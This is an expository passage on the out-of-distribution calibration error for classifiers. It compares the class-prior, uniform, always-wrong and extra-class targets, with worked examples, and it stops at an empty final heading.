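# Out-of-distribution calibration error: measuring confidence on inputs that have no correct label

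## Why the usual calibration error cannot be computed on some inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers output a probability for every class, and people act on those probabilities. For example, a hospital may accept a classifier's diagnosis when the probability is high and pass the case to a doctor when it is low. Researchers therefore check the probabilities, usually by comparing them with how often the classifier's answers are right. This check does not work on an input that belongs to none of the classes, because no answer on the list is right.

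The out-of-distribution calibration error (OCE) measures calibration on inputs that have no correct label. Because answers on these inputs cannot be marked right or wrong, Dey, Xu and colleagues proposed using the share of the most common class instead, in *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (2022, final version 2025).

### Confidence, prior and posterior

Suppose a classifier sorts a veterinary clinic's photographs into cats, dogs and toads, and 70% of the photographs show cats, 20% dogs and 10% toads. These shares are the *class prior*, the probability of each class before anyone looks at the photograph. Pointed ears appear in 60% of the cat photographs, 30% of the dog photographs and none of the toad photographs. When a new photograph shows an animal with pointed ears, Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability of each class given the input. Each class's posterior is its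 prior multiplied by the rate at which the class produces such an input, divided by the sum of these products over all classes.

$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{pointed ears}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0} = \frac{0.42}{0.48} = 0.875$$

The same sum gives 0.125 for dog and 0 for toad.

Nobody knows these rates for every possible arrangement of pixels, so a real classifier learns to estimate the posterior from labelled examples. For this photograph it might output 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for toad. The largest of these numbers, 0.90, is the classifier's *confidence*, and its class, cat, is the predicted class. Because the probabilities sum to one, confidence with K classes is always at least 1/K, which is one third here.

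### Calibration and the expected calibration error

A classifier is *calibrated* when its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses the weather forecast as her illustration: if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. For a classifier the usual condition concerns confidence alone. Among all inputs that receive confidence c, the predicted class should be correct a fraction c of the time:

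$$P\bigl(Y = \text{predicted class} \mid \text{confidence} = c\bigr) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Here Y is the true class. A stricter version applies to the whole list of probabilities. Among inputs that receive 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three classes should occur in those proportions. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) points out that a test set seldom holds enough inputs with the same list of probabilities to check this, so most researchers check only the condition on confidence.

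Even that condition needs an approximation, since two inputs rarely receive exactly the same confidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts n labelled inputs into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence. It then takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

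In this formula, |B_m| is the number of inputs in bin m, acc(B_m) is the fraction of them that the classifier labeled correctly, and conf(B_m) is its mean confidence on them.

Suppose 100 labelled photographs fall into two bins. The first holds 60 photographs with a mean confidence of 0.95, and the classifier is right on 54 of them, an accuracy of 0.90. The second holds 40 with a mean confidence of 0.70, and the classifier is right on 30, an accuracy of 0.75. Then

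$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.75 - 0.70| = 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05$$

The classifier is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. Without the absolute values, the two errors would nearly cancel, leaving a difference of 0.01 between overall confidence (0.85) and overall accuracy (0.84).

A perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE of 0. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), from which many later authors take the measure, reported an ECE of about 0.165 for a 110-layer image network on a 100-class task, and about 0.013 after a simple correction. The value depends somewhat on how the analyst draws the bins, but this section concerns a more basic problem.

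The usual expected calibration error (ECE) cannot be computed on inputs that have no correct label because it includes acc(B_m), the fraction of predictions in bin B_m that match the true class. Pavlovic works through an example with nine inputs, listing the three class probabilities, the predicted class and the true class for each, and gets an ECE of about 0.104. Without the true classes, we could still bin the inputs and average the confidences in each bin, but we could not compute any bin's accuracy. Better binning would not supply the missing labels, and Pavlovic notes that the refinements of ECE she surveys also assume that true labels exist.

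### Three situations under one name

*In-distribution* (ID) inputs come from the region where the training distribution has high density, which loosely means inputs like those the classifier learned from. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs come from outside that region. Researchers use "OOD" for at least three situations, and ECE can be computed in only one of them.

In the mildest case, usually called covariate shift, the classes are familiar but their appearance has changed. A blurred photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so someone can label it, the classifier's answer is still right or wrong, and ECE still works as intended. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured ECE under this kind of change on a large scale. They applied 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths, to the test photographs of two standard image collections,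 and found that calibration worsened as the distortion grew. Classifiers whose calibration the researchers had corrected on clean images did well under slight distortion and much less well under heavy distortion.

The usual calibration error can also be computed when the changes to the images are not artificial. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the test images differ from the training images for practical reasons, such as a different mammography scanner, staining protocol for tissue samples or geographical location. Every test image has a correct label within its task. They also used a collection of texture images, unrelated to any of the tasks, to help adjust the classifiers' confidence, but did not compute a calibration error on them.

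When an input shows an object from a class outside the label set, none of the labels the classifier can choose is correct. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a cactus and outputs probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85. Even if the picture is sharp and anyone can recognize the cactus, "cactus" is not one of the classifier's labels. Zhu and colleagues define OOD data as inputs whose labels lie outside the set of training labels. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020), which deals with classifying the individual pixels of a scene, likewise defines an OOD example as one without a true label.

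Finally, some inputs show no object at all. Dey and colleagues test image classifiers on squares of random pixels, and classifiers of tabular data on points far from every training example. Unlike the cactus, random pixels would have no correct label however many object classes we added to the list.

*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows that these situations are not always clearly separated. It compares three kinds of input to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Corrupted copies of the same photographs change the style but keep the classes. CIFAR-100, a sister collection, changes the classes and roughly keeps the style. SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, changes both. All three count as OOD, so a reader has to find out which one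 an author means before interpreting a result. Tian and colleagues observe that work on calibration concentrates on changed style, while work on detecting OOD inputs concentrates on changed classes. A claim of good "OOD calibration" may therefore rest on ordinary ECE over blurred but labelled images, which does not measure confidence on inputs like the cactus. From here on, OOD mainly means inputs with no correct class on the list.

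### Why accuracy has no agreed meaning there

We could still define accuracy on objects from outside the label set by counting every prediction as wrong. The cat–dog classifier's prediction for the cactus would be wrong because a cactus is neither a cat nor a dog. Accuracy on such objects would then always be 0, so every gap in the ECE formula would equal the mean confidence of its bin, and ECE would equal average confidence.

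Under this convention, no classifier could score well. Perfect calibration would require a confidence of 0, but confidence cannot fall below 1/K for a classifier with K classes. The lowest possible error would be 0.5 for the cat–dog classifier and 0.1 for a classifier with ten classes. The convention therefore penalizes a classifier for having to choose from its designers' list of classes.

Adding a "none of these" class would make the cactus a labelled input again. But it would also create a different classifier that needs training examples of "none of these", and it is far from obvious what those examples should be. Ovadia and colleagues leave such classifiers out of their comparison partly for this reason. Comparing a classifier trained on outside examples with one that was not may tell us little about either.

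Human judgement does not solve this problem either. People sometimes disagree about labels, for instance when a photograph is small and pixelated, and Pavlovic describes work that uses the annotators' votes as the target. If seven in ten say cat, the classifier should give cat a probability of 0.7. This is reasonable when the photograph shows one of the animals on the list. But if ten annotators had to vote on whether a cactus is a cat or a dog, their votes might only reflect which animal it looks more like, and it is hard to see why a classifier should reproduce them.

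Even the argument for an accuracy of 0 is weaker when the input is random pixels. The prediction "dog" is wrong for a picture of a cactus because a cactus is not a dog, but random pixels show no object for the prediction to be wrong about. One analyst might count the prediction as an error and another might discard it, and the definition of calibration gives no basis for choosing between them.

### The posterior where the input density is zero

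ECE uses right and wrong answers as a stand-in for the true posterior, which nobody can observe directly. For inputs that the training distribution never produces, such as the cactus, the true posterior is mathematically undefined, not just unknown.

The posterior is a ratio. Writing p(x) for the density of inputs and p(x, y) for the joint density of inputs and classes,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)}$$

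In the clinic example, suppose the new photograph shows spines, which appear in none of the clinic's photographs of cats, dogs or toads. Bayes' rule then divides 0.7 × 0 by 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0, and zero divided by zero has no value. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, state that the posterior is "simply not defined" in this setting. More precisely, probability theory fixes a conditional probability only up to changes on sets of inputs that have probability zero. Across a region where the density is zero, any class probabilities are therefore consistent with the distribution of the data.

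Training inherits the gap. The standard way to train a classifier is to minimise the average of −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Müller and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\Bigl[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,q(y \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when they coincide. The average runs over inputs in proportion to p(x). Where p(x) is zero an input has no weight, and the classifier's output there can change from 0.02 to 0.98 without altering the expected loss. More data from the same distribution would not help, since none of it would fall in the region.

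A classifier's behavior in such regions then depends on the network's design and on chance in training. Müller and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 small networks, identical except for the random seed. They trained the networks on only two distinct inputs, the number 0, which belongs to class 0, and the number 1, which belongs to class 1. All the networks learned both answers, but each behaved differently between 0 and 1, where there was no training data. When the researchers added a little random noise to the training inputs, so that some landed between 0 and 1, the networks became much more predictable there.

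Larger problems show the same pattern. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compares five networks trained on the same data. All five correctly spread their probability across the classes where the classes overlap, but away from the data, some spread it while others concentrated it on one class. In text classification, *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation* (2022) reports that the same OOD sentence can receive completely different probabilities under different random seeds. None of these networks is closer to the truth than the others on such inputs, because the training distribution doesn't define correct probabilities for them.

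Mukhoti and colleagues point out that ambiguity between classes is meaningful only for in-distribution inputs, where one could in principle collect many similar inputs and count how often each class occurs. An output of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog describes a blurred animal well, but it can't describe class frequencies for a cactus, because no similar input would be a cat or a dog.

Strictly, the argument applies only to inputs with exactly zero density, which *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) calls out-of-support. Dey and colleagues define OOD inputs as those outside the high-density region, which can include inputs that are merely very rare. Unlike zero-density inputs, these rare inputs have a posterior, so there is a right answer to learn, although learning it is hard. The difference is small in practice, because a finite training set will probably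 contain no examples of either kind, and Müller and colleagues find that predictions get worse as inputs become less likely, well before the likelihood reaches zero.

A classifier outputs probabilities even for inputs that have no correct label. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) explains that training teaches a model how inputs relate to classes only inside the training domain, yet the model has to produce a distribution over the classes for every input. Ovadia and colleagues noted that fully OOD inputs have no true label and published histograms of confidence for them instead of an ECE. In their small experiment with handwritten digits, most methods gave high confidence to images of a quite different kind.

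Histograms of this sort can rank classifiers by confidence, but they cannot show how much of the confidence is excess. Calculating the excess requires subtracting a second number from the confidence, and the data do not provide one. If a ten-class classifier gives random pixels a confidence of 0.4, the error could be 0.4, 0.3 or 0, depending on whether the second number is 0, 0.1 or 0.4. Someone therefore has to choose that number and defend the choice.

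## Choosing the target: the case for the class prior

Dey and colleagues chose the class prior. For an OOD input, they want a classifier to give every class the probability it had before anyone saw the input, so the classifier's confidence should equal the share of the most common class. The OCE is the average distance between that confidence and that share. At the veterinary clinic, where 70% of the photographs show cats, the ideal confidence for a photograph of a cactus would be 0.70.

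The argument for assigning a cactus a 70% probability of being a cat rests on Bayes' rule and one added premise, which is more plausible for some inputs than for others. The number looks odd at first because nobody believes a cactus has that chance of being a cat.

### From equal densities to the prior

Write f_y(x) for the *class-conditional density*, which measures how readily class y produces the input x. Where the training distribution has high density, the right output is the true posterior, given by Bayes' rule:

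$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{f_y(x)\,P(y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,P(k)}$$

Outside that region, Dey and colleagues argue, nothing favours one class over another. They therefore take all the class-conditional densities to be equal there:

$$f_1(x) = f_2(x) = \dots = f_K(x) = c$$

(Their printed version has the same class index on both sides of the equation. This must be a slip, because any densities at all would satisfy it.) Putting c into Bayes' rule gives

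$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{c\,P(y)}{c\,\sum_{k} P(k)} = P(y)$$

since c cancels and the priors sum to one. The full target therefore has two parts, with g_y(x) standing for the probability that an ideal classifier would give to class y:

$$g_y(x) = \begin{cases} P(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ lies in the high-density region} \\ P(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The clinic's figures show what the premise contributes. Suppose that one photograph in a million shows spines, whichever animal it was meant to show. Multiplying each prior by one millionth and dividing by the sum of the products gives 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for toad, which are the priors again. Any other positive rate would give the same answer. If the rate is exactly zero, the posterior is undefined, and we can reach the prior only as a limit, by keeping the three rates equal as they shrink to zero.

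Now suppose spines are ten times as common in dog photographs as in the others, at ten in a million. The posterior becomes 0.25 for cat, 0.71 for dog and 0.04 for toad. If we make spines a thousand times rarer in all three classes, these probabilities stay the same. Bayes' rule depends on the ratios between the densities, so the posterior equals the class prior only if the input is equally rare in every class, however rare it is.

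### How the definition changed between versions

The argument was added late. The first version of the paper, *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (2022), states the two-part target as the goal of learning without deriving it. The seventh version does the same, and the step through equal densities does not appear until the ninth.

The early text is also not entirely consistent about the target. Its introduction calls for uniform confidence over the classes in the OOD region, and mentions self-driving cars and computer-assisted surgery, where a system should notice an abnormal reading. The formal statement a page later calls for the class prior. The two targets are the same only when all classes are equally common.

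The meaning of "OOD" also changed, which matters more for the argument. In 2022 Dey and colleagues counted an input as OOD only if it came from a distribution that did not overlap with the training distribution, though they noted that other researchers allow some overlap. The final version also counts inputs that the training distribution produces only very rarely.

Under the early definition, no data could show that the prior is wrong, because the true posterior does not exist where the density is zero. Any choice of probabilities there is a convention, and the prior is at least a natural one. Under the later definition, some OOD inputs do have a true posterior, so the assumption of equal densities becomes an empirical claim that can be false.

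### The premise in the Trunk simulation

The paper's Trunk simulation provides a test. It is named after Trunk, who wrote a 1979 paper on classification in many dimensions. The simulation has two equally common classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points with the identity matrix as its covariance. One cloud is centred on μ and the other on −μ, where the i-th coordinate of μ is 1/√i. In two dimensions, μ is therefore (1, 0.71), with length about 1.22.

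Because we know both densities exactly, we can write down the posterior at every point. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x+\mu\rVert^2 = 2\,\mu\cdot x$$

and with equal priors the posterior of the first class is the logistic function of this quantity:

$$P(\text{class 1} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\mu\cdot x}}$$

As x moves away from the centre in the direction of μ, the exponent grows without limit and the posterior tends to 1; in the opposite direction, the posterior tends to 0. The posterior stays at 0.5 only along the line through the centre perpendicular to μ.

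For this simulation, Dey and colleagues draw their OOD points from a sphere of radius 20 and treat a confidence near 0.5 as ideal. At distance 20 in the direction of μ, the density of the first class is about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁸ and that of the second is about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁹. Both are practically zero, but the first is about 2 × 10²¹ times the second, so the true posterior probability of the first class is almost exactly 1.

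On about 94% of the circle, the true posterior gives one of the classes more than 0.99. The larger of the two posterior probabilities averages about 0.991 over the whole circle. A classifier that returned the true posterior everywhere would therefore have an OCE of about 0.49, close to 0.50, the worst possible score with two equal classes. A classifier that ignored the input and always returned 0.5 would get a perfect score of 0.

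In the simulation, the conflict shrinks only slowly as the dimension increases and random directions tend to become closer to perpendicular to μ. In 100 dimensions, the correct posterior would still score about 0.44.

Another difficulty is that the target jumps at the edge of the high-density region. Suppose the edge passes through the point four units from the centre in the direction of μ. This is not an extreme choice, as about 2% of the first class lies even farther from the class mean. The true posterior at that point is 0.9999, so the target would be 0.9999 just inside the edge and 0.5 just outside, although nothing about the two classes changes there. Dey and colleagues describe the behaviour they want as gradual, with class probabilities near the training data and the prior far from it, but their two-part formula produces a jump whose size depends on where the edge is drawn.

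In several of their other simulations, they draw the training points only from a square and treat the empty band around it as the OOD region. This avoids the problem because the distribution ends at the edge of the square, so nothing in the band contradicts the prior.

### What the prior can and cannot represent

But a classifier is fitted only to the training points, without the formula for the two clouds. The 10,000 training points in this simulation contain almost no information about what happens at radius 20. The chance that any of them lies more than 10 units from the centre is less than one in a trillion.

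In a second possible world, the two classes swap places beyond radius 10. Training sets from the two worlds would look the same, so no method could use them to tell the worlds apart. At radius 20, a classifier that extends the pattern from the centre is right in the first world, but its probabilities are wrong by about 0.98 on average in the second. A classifier that returns 0.5 is wrong by about 0.49 in both. With no reason to prefer either world, 0.5 is the cautious choice.

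This defence seems right to me, but it changes what the target means. Dey and colleagues write that calibration aims to estimate the true predictive uncertainty of the points, including OOD points. In the Trunk simulation there is hardly any true uncertainty at radius 20, and they could have computed it, since they compare their classifiers with the true posterior inside the high-density region. The prior describes a reasonable belief for someone without evidence about the input, rather than how often the labels occur there.

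The argument also rests on the premise that we have no grounds for preferring one world over another. Suppose the clinic sorts animals by weight, and its records contain cats up to 8 kg and dogs up to 60 kg. An 80 kg animal lies outside the data, but any vet would call it a dog. A classifier that agreed with 0.99 confidence would be 0.29 away from the prior target. The premise can be plainly wrong for measurements like weight or temperature, where a trend often continues past the edge of the data.

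The premise is right for other inputs. Suppose the clinic's camera sometimes fails and saves a black image, and it fails equally often for every kind of animal. Then 70% of the black images come from cats' appointments. A confidence of 0.70 in "cat" is calibrated in the ordinary sense for these images, and someone could check it against the appointment book.

The cactus falls between these cases. There is no appointment to look up and no trend to extend, so no record could show whether 0.70 is right. The prior is a convention here, and we have to compare it with other conventions.

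### The uniform distribution

The best-known alternative is to give every class the same probability, 1/K. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, make this the definition of calibration on OOD inputs:

$$P(Y = j) = \frac{1}{K} \quad \text{for every class } j$$

Kong and colleagues write the definition as a condition on the class Y, but their OOD inputs include texts from classes outside the label set, so it can only sensibly apply to the classifier's output. In one of their tests, a language model is trained to sort messages into 15 newsgroups and then receives messages from five others. Its ideal confidence on those would be 1/15, or about 0.07. Kong and colleagues train toward the definition but do not measure how far the model is from meeting it. They instead evaluate how well a threshold on confidence identifies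 the OOD texts.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also train classifiers towards uniform outputs on a collection of outside examples. They mention in passing that one could train towards the class priors instead when some classes are more common than others, but say that uniform outputs worked well enough on their data. Their remark came about three years before the first version of Dey and colleagues' paper, but they did not use the prior to score anything.

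The choice made little difference to them because, when classes are equally common, the largest prior is 1/K and the two targets are the same. Many standard test collections, including the newsgroup messages, have classes of equal or nearly equal size. Dey and colleagues assume equal priors in their experiments with photographs and sample the training images accordingly, so we cannot use those results to determine which target is better.

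The targets differ when classes are unequal. In a hospital where 95% of scans are healthy and 5% show disease, a classifier with an OCE of zero would give random pixels a confidence of 0.95. If the hospital accepts any diagnosis with a confidence above 0.9, it would accept "healthy" for those pixels. With a uniform output, the confidence would be 0.5 and the image would go to a doctor.

On the clinic's black images, a classifier that returns the clinic's priors does better on average than one that returns a third for each class. Its standard training loss, the average of −log q for the true class, is about 0.80, compared with about 1.10 for the other. But its worst-case loss is higher. When the animal is a toad, its loss is 2.30, while the other classifier's is still 1.10.

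A uniform output also depends on how finely the classes are divided. If the clinic replaces "dog" with "terrier" and "other dog", the uniform probability that the animal is a dog rises from one third to one half, while the prior probability stays at 0.2. But dividing the cats into breeds would lower the largest prior, and with it the ideal confidence, so the prior target is also sensitive to the division.

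### Counting every prediction as wrong

A second alternative keeps the usual definition of accuracy and counts every prediction on an OOD input as an error. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) does this when computing a calibration error over a mixture of ordinary and OOD images, and credits Hendrycks and colleagues with proposing to include OOD examples. The ideal confidence on an OOD input is then 0, which, as we have seen, no classifier can reach.

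Suppose the K classes are equally common and a classifier returns 1/K for each of them on every OOD input. Its OCE is zero if the target is the class prior. If we instead count every prediction as wrong, its error is 0.10 with ten classes and 0.50 with two. The choice of target therefore determines whether the two-class classifier is perfectly calibrated or overconfident by 50 percentage points.

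When the K classes are equally likely, however, the two conventions differ only by a constant. Confidence is never below 1/K, so a classifier's error is exactly 1/K higher when the target is zero than when it is 1/K. On a set containing only OOD inputs, both conventions therefore rank classifiers with the same label set in the same order.

The uniform target and the convention of counting every prediction as wrong produce the same ranking even when some classes are more common than others, because both score the lowest possible confidence as best. Nandy and colleagues can therefore train their networks towards uniform outputs on OOD images and score them as though the ideal confidence were 0 without the two aims conflicting.

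The prior target can produce a different order. The table shows the errors of three possible outputs for the clinic's photograph of a cactus.

| Output for cat, dog and toad | Error against the class prior | Error against the uniform distribution | Error if every prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.33 |

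The classifier that is 90% sure the cactus is a cat does better against the prior than the one that spreads its probability evenly. I doubt many users would agree with this ranking. The ranking follows from the absolute value in the OCE, which treats confidence below the largest prior as the same kind of error as confidence above it.

Counting every prediction as wrong works only if the predictions really are wrong. Nandy and colleagues test a ten-class classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and take their OOD images from the STL-10 dataset. Nine of STL-10's ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, are also classes in CIFAR-10. A classifier that recognises a truck in one of these images is right, but the convention counts its answer as an error.

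### Adding a class for everything else

The last alternative is to add a "none of these" class to the list. The ideal output for the cactus then gives that class a probability of 1, so the ideal confidence is 1. The right confidence for this photograph is therefore 0, 0.33, 0.70 or 1, depending on the convention.

The ordinary ECE then works again, but the classifier needs outside examples for training, and the choice of examples can greatly affect the result. In a related experiment, Nandy and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort images into just two classes, "inside" and "outside". They trained one with CIFAR-10 as the inside and CIFAR-100 as the outside, and the other with the roles reversed. They then tested both on photographs of textures, which belong to neither collection. The first classifier rated a texture as more likely to be outside than an ordinary test image 99.7% of the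 time. The second did so only 65.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

These were separate detectors, not classifiers with an extra class. But designers would also have to train an extra class on outside examples, so its probability for an unfamiliar input may reflect which examples they happened to collect.

The old class prior does not work as a target once "none of these" is added to the list of labels. If the clinic's classifier gives the cactus a probability of 0.98 for "none of these", it has done very well, but its confidence would be 0.28 too high compared with the old largest prior of 0.70. A new prior that includes the extra class would require the share of photographs that show none of the three animals, and we cannot estimate that from the clinic's labelled photographs of cats, dogs and toads. The OCE therefore needs a fixed label set, and comparing two classifiers by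 OCE makes sense only if they choose from the same list.

### Which target suits which use

The prior is most suitable when every input belongs to a listed class but may be uninformative, as with the black images. It also suits a system that must choose from the list and weighs the probabilities against how bad each mistake would be. For example, if the clinic has to prepare a cage before anyone can see the animal, it should prepare one for a cat.

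The uniform target is safer when low confidence is a signal to call a person, as in the hospital, because it keeps confidence on foreign inputs as low as the number of classes allows, even if one class is much more common than the rest. Counting every prediction as wrong is appropriate when users read confidence as the chance that the answer is correct and will judge the classifier on every answer, including those on inputs it should never have received. An extra class is worthwhile if the designers can retrain the classifier and have a fair idea of what the foreign inputs will look like.

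The choice of target matters much less when classes are equally common, because the prior is then the uniform distribution and the third convention only adds a constant. An OCE for unequal classes is hard to interpret without the largest prior, because an OCE of zero means a confidence of 0.10 on OOD inputs with ten equally common classes and 0.95 in the hospital example.

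## Computing the out-of-distribution calibration error

With the class prior as the target, the OCE is simple to compute, and no step needs a label. For n OOD inputs x₁, …, xₙ, Dey and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{OCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl|\max_{y}\hat P(y \mid x_i) - \max_{y} P(y)\Bigr|$$

Here P̂(y|xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y for input i. The first maximum is therefore the classifier's confidence, and the second is the largest class prior. Writing cᵢ for the confidence and π for the largest prior gives

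$$\mathrm{OCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|c_i - \pi|$$

The steps are:

1. Fix the label set and the class prior, and note the largest prior π.
2. Run the classifier on n OOD inputs, whose choice can change the result a great deal.
3. Keep the largest probability it gives for each input.
4. Subtract π from each of these confidences.
5. Average the absolute values of the differences.

Suppose a classifier has three classes with priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so π is 0.5, and we run it on five OOD inputs.

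| Input | Confidence | Confidence minus 0.5 | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The OCE is 0.18. The average confidence exceeds the largest prior by only 0.14, because the fourth input's confidence is below the prior and cancels part of the excess on the others.

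The OCE compares the confidence on every input with the same number, so we can compute the gap for each input separately, without bins. The ECE needs bins because a single prediction is either right or wrong, so measuring accuracy requires a group of inputs.

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) uses the abbreviation OCE for a different measure, "overconfidence calibration error", which covers only predictions with a confidence of at least 99.7%. At most 0.3% of these should be wrong, and the measure is their actual error rate divided by 0.3%, so a value of 3.5 means 3.5 times as many errors as allowed. Unlike the measure described here, it needs labels and can exceed 1.

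### Relation to mean maximum confidence

Researchers had been averaging confidence on OOD inputs for years before the OCE appeared. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested image classifiers on unrelated photographs and on noise. They reported the *mean maximum confidence* (MMC), which is the average of the cᵢ, and treated lower values as better.

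To see how the two measures differ, split each gap into an excess, when confidence is above π, and a shortfall, when it is below. Let E be the average excess over all n inputs and S the average shortfall. Then

$$\mathrm{OCE} = E + S \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{MMC} - \pi = E - S$$

In the example, E is 0.16 and S is 0.02, so their sum is again 0.18 and their difference 0.14. The OCE is therefore never smaller than the distance between MMC and π, and it can be much larger. At the veterinary clinic, where π is 0.7, a classifier might give half of the OOD photographs a confidence of 1.0 and the other half 0.4. Its MMC would be exactly 0.7, but its OCE would be 0.3.

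When all K classes are equally common, no shortfall is possible, because the largest prior is 1/K and confidence is never below that. Every difference cᵢ − 1/K is then zero or positive, the absolute value changes nothing, and

$$\mathrm{OCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(c_i - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr) = \mathrm{MMC} - \frac{1}{K}$$

For equal classes, the OCE is the older measure, MMC, minus a constant, so both rank classifiers with the same label set identically. The ideal OCE is 0 for any number of classes, whereas an MMC of 0.1 is ideal for ten classes but far too high for a hundred. Dey and colleagues plot MMC in their simulations, which always have two equal classes and therefore an ideal MMC of 0.5, and use OCE for the benchmark datasets.

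We can use the identity to convert results that Hein and colleagues published years before the OCE existed to OCE values. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have classes of equal size, so their constants are 0.1 and 0.01. In the table, "noise training" means adding noise images to the training data and training the network to give them low confidence.

| Training images | Training method | OOD test images | MMC | OCE |
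|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise training | SVHN | 0.327 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Noise | 0.825 | 0.725 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise training | Noise | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | SVHN | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | Noise | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise training | Noise | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The zeros are accurate to three decimals. They show that training on noise reduced confidence on noise to the lowest possible value, although the test noise came from the same generator as the training noise.

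Networks trained on SVHN need more care because the ten digits are not equally common in house numbers. Hein and colleagues report an MMC of 0.100 on noise for one such network, so it gave almost every noise image the uniform output. If the most common digit made up, for example, 19% of the labels, each confidence would be 0.09 below the largest prior, and the OCE would be 0.09. Subtracting 1/K instead of the largest prior would give 0.

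### Range and comparison across label sets

Confidence lies between 1/K and 1. The largest gap therefore occurs at one of these two ends, and

$$0 \;\le\; \mathrm{OCE} \;\le\; \max\Bigl(1-\pi,\;\; \pi-\frac{1}{K}\Bigr)$$

With K equal classes, the upper limit on the OCE is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two classes, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Dey and colleagues report an OCE of 0.90 for one method trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. That is the worst possible score with ten equal classes, so the average confidence must have been very close to 1.

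Because the limits of the OCE depend on the number of classes, K, the same OCE can describe quite different behaviour. An OCE of 0.45 means an average confidence of 0.95 with two equal classes, but 0.46 with a hundred. Dividing the OCE by its largest possible value gives 0.90 for the two-class classifier and about 0.45 for the other. This division is only a suggestion of this report, and Dey and colleagues publish the plain values. It does not make two label sets equally difficult, so it is best to give the plain OCE and K as well.

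When classes are unequal, a fully confident classifier can get a better OCE than one that divides its confidence evenly. In the hospital where 95% of scans are healthy, π is 0.95 and K is 2. Full confidence on every foreign image gives an OCE of only 0.05. An even split between the two diagnoses gives 0.45, which is the worst possible score. Dividing by 0.45 would give the fully confident classifier a score of 0.11, which would make it look good.

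For such classes, reporting the excess E and the shortfall S separately is more informative. An analyst who worries about overconfidence can divide E by 1 − π, the most that confidence can exceed the prior. This ratio is 0.05/0.05 = 1 for the fully confident hospital classifier, which is indeed as overconfident as possible. A reader who has only the published OCE, MMC and π can recover both parts, since E = (OCE + MMC − π)/2 and S = (OCE − MMC + π)/2.

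### Which prior to subtract

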